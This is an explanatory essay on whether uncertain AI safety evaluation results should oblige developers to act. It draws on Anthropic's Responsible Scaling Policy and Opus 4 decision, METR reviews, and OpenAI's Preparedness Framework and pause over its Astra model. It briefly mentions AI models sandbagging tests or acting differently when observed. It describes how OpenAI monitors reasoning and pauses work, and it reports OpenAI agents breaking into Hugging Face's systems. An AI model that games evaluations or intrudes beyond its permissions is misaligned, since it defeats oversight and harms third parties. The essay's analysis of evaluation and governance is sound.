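# Whether uncertain AI safety findings should require developers to act

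## Why safety evaluations end in hedged conclusions

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI developers evaluate their own models, usually before release, and some outside organisations do similar work. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities they test for and set out what they will do if they find them. Evaluators often cannot say for certain whether a capability is present, so they conclude that the danger is possible or probable. Such a hedged finding leaves it unclear whether the developer has to act.

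METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published such a finding on 5 November 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk that AI would automate research and development (R&D). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but added, "we think it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". An early warning threshold is set below the dangerous level, and crossing it calls for preparation or closer study.

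Whether Anthropic has to act as a result depends on whether it had promised to respond to a plausible crossing or only to an established one, and on whether anyone could hold it to the promise. The word "plausible" gives no number, and METR also considered the risk low. Developers hedge in the same way about their own models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, "though this assessment is uncertain".

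### From a test to a decision

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the usual evaluation procedure. Evaluators start from a threat, meaning a route by which the model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act and can be run safely, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model from release or stopping its training until the risk has been dealt with.

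Biological weapons illustrate the gaps between those steps. The threat might be a layperson who makes a virus with a chatbot's help, while the proxy tasks could be written questions about virology or faulty laboratory procedures for the model to correct. Somebody then has to judge what the model's score means. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes an OpenAI study in which participants completed written tasks related to biological threats. The researchers treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 from an expert as a sign of increased concern, but acknowledged that this threshold was fairly arbitrary and that much depended on who did the marking.

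A safety evaluation rarely ends in a simple decision to release the model or not. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before the developer decides. A developer worried about hacking or biological risks may train the model to decline certain requests from the general public. The developer may also disclose the problem or postpone the release.

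Developers also test for precursor capabilities, which are expected to appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop if they find them. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show how wide the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability is, or that there is a gap. The two could appear together if the same improvement in training produced both.

### Where the doubt comes from

Evaluators see only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model through a process called elicitation. If a model completes a task, they know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools. A shortage of time makes this problem worse. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A standard that several evaluation organisations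 have adopted describes at least 20 business days as often necessary.

A model's failure on a test can also go out of date. The clearest example is still an old one from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that provides a model with tools and instructions. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). A developer that releases a model because it scored low is therefore also assuming that nobody will later build scaffolding that makes the model much more capable.

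A model's failure at a proxy task also provides little reassurance if the model could cause the harm without being able to do that task. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify assuming that the task is necessary, given enough knowledge of how attackers work. They see no clear way to justify that assumption for an AI system acting on its own, which might take a route no human would think of.

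Models may also notice that they are being tested. A model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better when it seems to be under observation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task itself. If he is right, the hidden pursuit of such goals is a smaller concern today than the possibility, which also worries him, that results may not hold outside the test setting.

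METR's work at Anthropic suggests that better access can narrow a question without removing most of the doubt. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend beyond such tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public version had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities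 that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, even as the field gains experience.

### What a result can prove

Researchers disagree about how much a developer can conclude from a pass or a fail. Righetti sees a "weird one-directionality" in dangerous-capability tests. He thinks a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. His examples are biology tests from 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute asked models questions that a web search could not easily answer, and they did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question. That did not show that a layperson could make a weapon, because knowing facts about viruses is different from getting a laboratory procedure to work. So the start-up FutureHouse tested whether models could correct faulty procedures, and they did much worse than a PhD researcher. If they had passed, a sceptic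 could still have replied that a layperson would not know what to ask or would lack the manual skill to follow the advice.

Righetti's fear was that models would pass every test in existence while decision-makers still found the evidence too flimsy for costly measures.

Barnett and Thiergart instead argue that a pass conclusively establishes the ability the model displayed, while a failure proves little. Evaluations, they say, cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. On this view, even concluding that a model is "probably safe" because it failed assumes too much.

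The two positions are closer than they look, since much depends on whom the evaluators are trying to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than an amateur could, especially if they are allowed to retrain it or use a version without safety training. Righetti's example concerns amateurs, and a model's failure on a test is good evidence about what they could do with it, as long as the tools stay the same. It is much weaker evidence about what a hostile state could do, and very weak evidence about a system that acts on its own and may use abilities its testers never found. Righetti's footnotes also qualify the evidence about amateurs. The human experts in the FutureHouse study could use tools and the models could not, so the results may have understated the models' abilities.

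So on either account, evaluations will produce hedged findings for models in the middle range, which pass the easier tests but haven't been tried on the realistic ones. Righetti proposes to shrink that range with a much harder test. Non-experts would each receive $50,000 and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and would spend perhaps three months trying to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the rest would have only the internet. He wants experts and decision-makers to agree beforehand on tests realistic enough to justify action. But he concedes that even with this trial, people could still argue over whether it would be alarming enough if 5% of the participants succeeded, or whether it would take 50%.

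### Standard of proof and burden of proof

That last question concerns the standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before anyone acts on it. The standard is easily confused with the burden of proof, which determines whether those who call a model dangerous or those who call it safe must supply the evidence.

Suppose a framework requires tighter security once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and evaluators put the chance that it can at 30%. On that evidence, the developer may carry on as before if the standard is "more likely than not", but must act if the standard is one chance in ten. Now suppose that nobody ran the decisive laboratory trial because it cost too much, and that no one can give a useful probability estimate. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer may carry on if critics have to show danger, but if the developer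 has to show safety, it must tighten security or pay for the trial.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, find this divide in the policy literature. They read Righetti as assuming that policymakers will need to prove that models are dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by contrast, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors do. Developers could present that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But the UK institute has cautioned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If tests can rarely prove danger and cannot certify safety, whoever has the burden of proof will often fail to meet it, and a framework that doesn't assign the burden leaves much of the outcome undecided.

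Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. This criticism of the argument does not show that the risk was high. If Anthropic bears the burden of proof, it has to support its claim better, whereas critics who bore that burden would still have to start building a case.

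Barnett and Thiergart propose regulations that would require an AI developer to stop development if evaluations show a sufficiently high probability of danger, or if it cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests, such as that elicitation was adequate and the proxy tasks were valid.

### The if-then design

Safety frameworks are mostly conditional promises. If a model reaches a defined level of ability, called a capability threshold, then the developer will strengthen its protections, or halt deployment or development if it cannot do so in time. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explains in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that his team wanted to work out what dangerous-capability evaluations should be for. A common answer was that they should set the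 thresholds that trigger protective measures.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such protocols. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

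The wording of the triggers matters a lot when findings are hedged. In the versions that METR collected, Amazon promised safeguards when "evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Meta's trigger was a model "assessed to have reached" the critical level. OpenAI wrote of models that "reach" a threshold, which leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that a model has reached it. "Demonstrate" sounds like a demanding standard of proof and "assessed" like a softer one, but none of these phrases specifies a probability. A developer that finds it "plausible" that a model has crossed a threshold could read most of them as requiring action or as not requiring it.

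### Three meanings of "mandatory"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The word "required" is ambiguous, because a response can be required by a company's own promise, a contract or a law, and some of these bind developers much more strongly than others.

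The commitment is usually a company's own promise. Staff, customers and the press may take it seriously, but the company can also rewrite it, and all twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates. Executives of six AI companies made the same kind of promise in autumn 2026, when they signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR describes the steps as voluntary.

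The other party to a contract can enforce it, but only on the matters it covers. The terms of the November assessment govern what METR may publish. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An agreement that Anthropic would hold back a model if METR found a crossing "plausible" would be a different and much stronger commitment.

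A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it, and a public authority can enforce it. But a developer's promise can also become legally binding while staying as vague as the developer wrote it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but lets them define its thresholds.

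## How Anthropic acted on biological weapons risks it could not rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections than it had given any earlier model and said it did not know whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time had a rule for such cases, which the triggers in Amazon's, Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks do not settle.

### The rule for doubtful cases

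Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until Opus 4, all Anthropic models ran under ASL-2, a baseline that included training models to refuse dangerous requests and guarding against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 protections had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. They also had to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most other attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without safeguards.

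Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. It called this capability threshold CBRN-3.

Whenever a new model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in how people could prompt, equip or retrain it. Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm and produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of a version without safety training, and forecast how the results might change before the next round of tests. If it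 could not make this case, Anthropic promised, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

Those words create a rule-out standard, under which protections apply unless the developer can show that its model has not reached the threshold. An uncertain finding was therefore enough to trigger them. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw a long period in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but would still be "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction".

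The words "to our satisfaction" gave Anthropic considerable discretion. The company gave no probability for "unlikely", and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether it had made its case. If they chose to release the model, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but did not need approval from either.

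Anthropic had adopted this approach in October 2024. Its first policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the company came to think could miss new risks or be too cautious about the danger that mattered. Replacing them with an overall argument let the company use better tests as they appeared, but outsiders could no longer predict which result would lead to which decision.

### A decision made before the results

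Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on biological weapons tasks. According to the fuller report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to apply the protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established a need. It wanted them ready before they were required and expected to improve them through use.

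Opus 4 is an imperfect test of the rule because Anthropic had chosen to apply ASL-3 before the results turned out ambiguous and the policy required it. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was "required" to raise its protections when it had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, but later wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Because the company had the protections ready, it did not have to settle which description was right.

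### The uplift trial

A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. These trials are expensive and rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside companies supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

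The control group scored 25% on average, with a spread of plus or minus 13 points. Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (plus or minus 11), and those with Opus 4 scored 63% (plus or minus 13). The average score was 2.53 times the control group's with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. In an earlier round, the ratio for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 after Deloitte updated the rubric.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while one of at least 5 times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out.

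That was reasonable, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9 times, which is above the threshold. With so few participants and such widely spread scores, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial did not establish danger either. Every participant, including those who had Opus 4, made at least one critical error, and Anthropic considers written plans a substantially weaker proxy for real attempts, which also require laboratory skill, materials and persistence. The upper threshold was also too high for this experiment, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative criterion, but participants could have met it only if it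 referred to their score itself, since their lead over the control group could not exceed 0.75.

The other biological tests pointed in several directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
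| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Ordering dangerous DNA undetected | A workable design that also evades screening | Not met | Not met |

Opus 4 crossed the upper threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessors on the knowledge questions. Anthropic considered those questions an unreliable test because people graded the answers by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of making a weapon, but still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

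Anthropic still had to use considerable judgement in applying the rule to Sonnet 4. On both virology tasks, the model scored in the middle zone, where Anthropic's instructions called for further evaluation, but the company released it without ASL-3 protections. Anthropic relied on the specialists' view that the model was clearly weaker than Opus 4, and on an uplift trial of an earlier and probably less capable version. A stricter reader of the policy could have demanded ASL-3 for any model that did not score below the lower line on every important test. Anthropic instead considered whether the evidence as a whole ruled the capability out.

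*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference. But the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which weakens the common argument that a novice would fail for lack of hands-on skill. The pilot was too small and its procedures too basic to settle either point, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

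### What the protections consisted of and cost

The most important new measure was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that checked users' requests and Opus 4's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mainly at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards and would let someone extract help over many steps. Anthropic also ran slower monitoring after the fact, rewarded people who reported jailbreaks, and used outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Vetted organisations with legitimate scientific needs could get exemptions.

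Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. An employee who needed access had to give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit would make them slow to copy and a thief easier to catch.

These measures were not very expensive for Anthropic. It reported moderate additional computing costs and expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to require. The company released Opus 4 with the protections on and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

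The policy would have been much more demanding if the protections had not been ready. Anthropic would first have had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, it had promised to withdraw the model or, where the weak point was security, to delete the weights, and it would have paused the training of comparable or more capable models until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic did not have to act on any of these promises for Opus 4. The case shows that a developer will act on an unresolved danger when the response is manageable and already built, but it is little evidence of what a developer would do if the response meant months of delay.

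Protections can also fail after a company has decided to apply them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, reports that Anthropic found a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates how large such a lapse can be.

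### Version 3.0 and the dropped pledge

Nine months after the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and gave biology as its main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies ended.

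Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* supports the complaint about tests. It finds that most publicly described multiple-choice tests in this area have rapidly saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

Ambiguous evidence alone was no reason for Anthropic to abandon its old rule-out standard, which existed for models it could not show to be either safe or dangerous. The company wrote that it had applied the relevant safeguards in such cases. But ambiguity had damaged its hope that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too, because "we cannot rule it out" had turned out to be a weak argument.

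Future protections were the more serious problem. Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", but that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

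Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) withdrew that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

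Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their standard before proceeding. Both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, so they don't cover a model whose only dangerous ability is in biology.

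The argument about competitors has merit, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it concerns "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise in advance, while the protections that the old policy had so far required were working at a cost it called reasonable. A narrower revision could have kept the duty to pause over biological weapons risks, where Anthropic knew what compliance involved, and relaxed it only for the safety levels it thought it could not reach.

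*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already questioned such promises in May 2025, as news of Opus 4's protections broke. It noted that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI systems and that plans like Anthropic's were voluntary. Anthropic illustrated the point in February 2026, when it withdrew its most demanding promise with its own board's approval. In its defence, the company explained the change openly and took on new duties to publish. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind after the August edition disclosed a lot of new information,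 some of which he found alarming.

Version 3.0 also treats uncertainty less uniformly. For sabotage by an AI system, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where it is "plausible" that the system could carry it out, so uncertainty about whether it could counts as crossing the threshold. For known biological weapons, Anthropic committed to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so the status of a particular model matters much less than it did for Opus 4. In every case, Version 3.0 recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which leaves the burden of proof on them. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's argument is adequate. If the argument relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

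### CB-1 and CB-2

The new policy split the biological and chemical danger into two thresholds, which Anthropic later called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 largely keeps the old concern about people with basic training and known weapons. In the February 2026 version, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, produce and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

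Anthropic applied both in June 2026, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It judged that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, although it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, both statements can be true only if the help does not extend to weapons of that exceptional scale. Anthropic still applied protections against both kinds of weapon, again as a precaution, though this time no finding required it to.

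Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company published its second risk report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). By then the wording of the threshold for novel weapons had changed. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet this new threshold.

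There is a case for setting the threshold at replacing experts, because almost any good research tool helps experts to some extent, whereas a model that replaces them would let many more groups attempt what only a few can attempt now. But the change also raised the threshold, so a model that greatly speeds up a team of specialists falls below it as long as the team still needs its specialists. Under the February wording, a finding that a model "may provide significant uplift" would have come close to crossing the threshold. If Anthropic had still applied the rule it used for Opus 4, that possibility alone would have been enough to require a response.

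It is also difficult to test whether a model can stand in for a scarce expert. In 2025, Anthropic had three main kinds of evidence when it ruled out that Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. One biosecurity expert questioned the model over two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model scored clearly below the lower cutoff. A set of questions about unusual biological engineering had no clear pass mark and no completed human baseline, so Anthropic treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak reassurance. It acknowledged that comparing each model with the previous one could hide a gradual approach to the threshold.

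An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence could check whether the newer judgement is better supported. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand such a review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for one.

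## How OpenAI treats models that may have reached a danger level

OpenAI has no general rule like the one Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, under which a model counted as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise. It has still acted on uncertain findings about its own models. Its strongest response came in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework.

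### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI set two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

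In biology, a High model gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, if connected to the right equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

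Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For each Critical threshold, OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had written example safeguards only for High models, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

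OpenAI's rules allow it to lower these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive can decide whether the evidence calls for a delay, and he would also have to answer for the cost of that delay.

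The group starts from automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. A score above its threshold suggests that the model may have reached a danger level, but the group's conclusion also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can find that the model has reached the danger level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Anthropic's old rule also required the company to argue that a realistic attacker could not draw the capability out of the model.

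### Promises that apply before proof

OpenAI's framework does attach some duties to evidence short of proof, and their strength varies with the wording.

| What OpenAI believes about the model | What OpenAI has promised |
|---|---|
| It has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, with risks that existing safeguards do not cover | To assess the model under the framework |
| It "appears likely to cross" a threshold | To start work on the safeguards, even without a formal finding |
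| Test scores indicate that it "may possess" Critical capabilities | Nothing definite: the advisory group may ask for deeper study |
| It is "forecasted to reach" Critical | To add safeguards and security controls during development |
| It has reached High | To have adequate safeguards before release |
| It has reached Critical | To have adequate safeguards during development too, and to halt until it has specified a Critical standard |

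Under these promises, OpenAI must provide extra protection for a model that it predicts will become Critical, but if a model's scores suggest that it may already be Critical, further study is optional. The company must begin building safeguards for a model that "appears likely" to be High, but read literally, the promises don't require it to finish them unless the advisory group formally finds that the model has reached that level.

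None of these phrases matches "we cannot rule it out", which is a weaker claim than "likely". The best argument for acting on it anyway is that OpenAI regards any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to take that uncertainty into account. If a test can only underestimate a model's abilities, a score near the danger level is a reason to prepare for a model above it.

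### Two early precautions

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as High in biology. It applied the safeguards for a High model as a precaution, without having shown that the model had reached the threshold. In June, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had outlined plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and more security controls.

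OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in that area. OpenAI said it had already been "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". That presumption resembles a rule-out standard, but it applied to OpenAI's preparations and not to what the company had to do before a release. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screened for misuse, and later checks to detect and disrupt attackers.

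Both decisions let OpenAI act on its doubts and still release a product, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A false alarm meant extra safeguards and some wrongly blocked requests. One at the Critical level could be much more disruptive, because OpenAI had tied that level to a halt in development.

The border between High and Critical is also hard to draw in cybersecurity. While preparing for High models, OpenAI described them as models that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions. A Critical model can also develop zero-day exploits against hardened systems, but it can attack more systems, exploit a wider range of flaws and work with less human help. Evaluators cannot establish any of these differences from a few successful attacks.

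### "We cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on recent internal tests of Astra and expert assessments, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The announcement said only that the tests showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in coding by AI agents. It gave no scores and no probability that Astra was Critical.

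OpenAI then paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger an interruption. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

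OpenAI introduced these steps with the word "accordingly", presenting them as a consequence of the hedged finding, but it is unclear whether its framework required them. If OpenAI forecast that Astra would become Critical, the framework required extra protection for the model during development. If OpenAI believed only that Astra might be Critical, the framework let the advisory group decide what to do next. OpenAI did not state which provision it was applying, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its response was required. The same is true of Anthropic's early decision on Opus 4.

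Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra activities that it had not yet moved to secure systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

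OpenAI slowed down only partly because of the hedged finding. It cited both the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When it later described the two-week pause, it mentioned only the incident. The clearest effects of the finding are the pause in insecure Astra work and a new monitoring rule. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools, and after 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

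When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue and sets a deadline. The framework has no such rule for a model's overall danger level.

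### From possible to established

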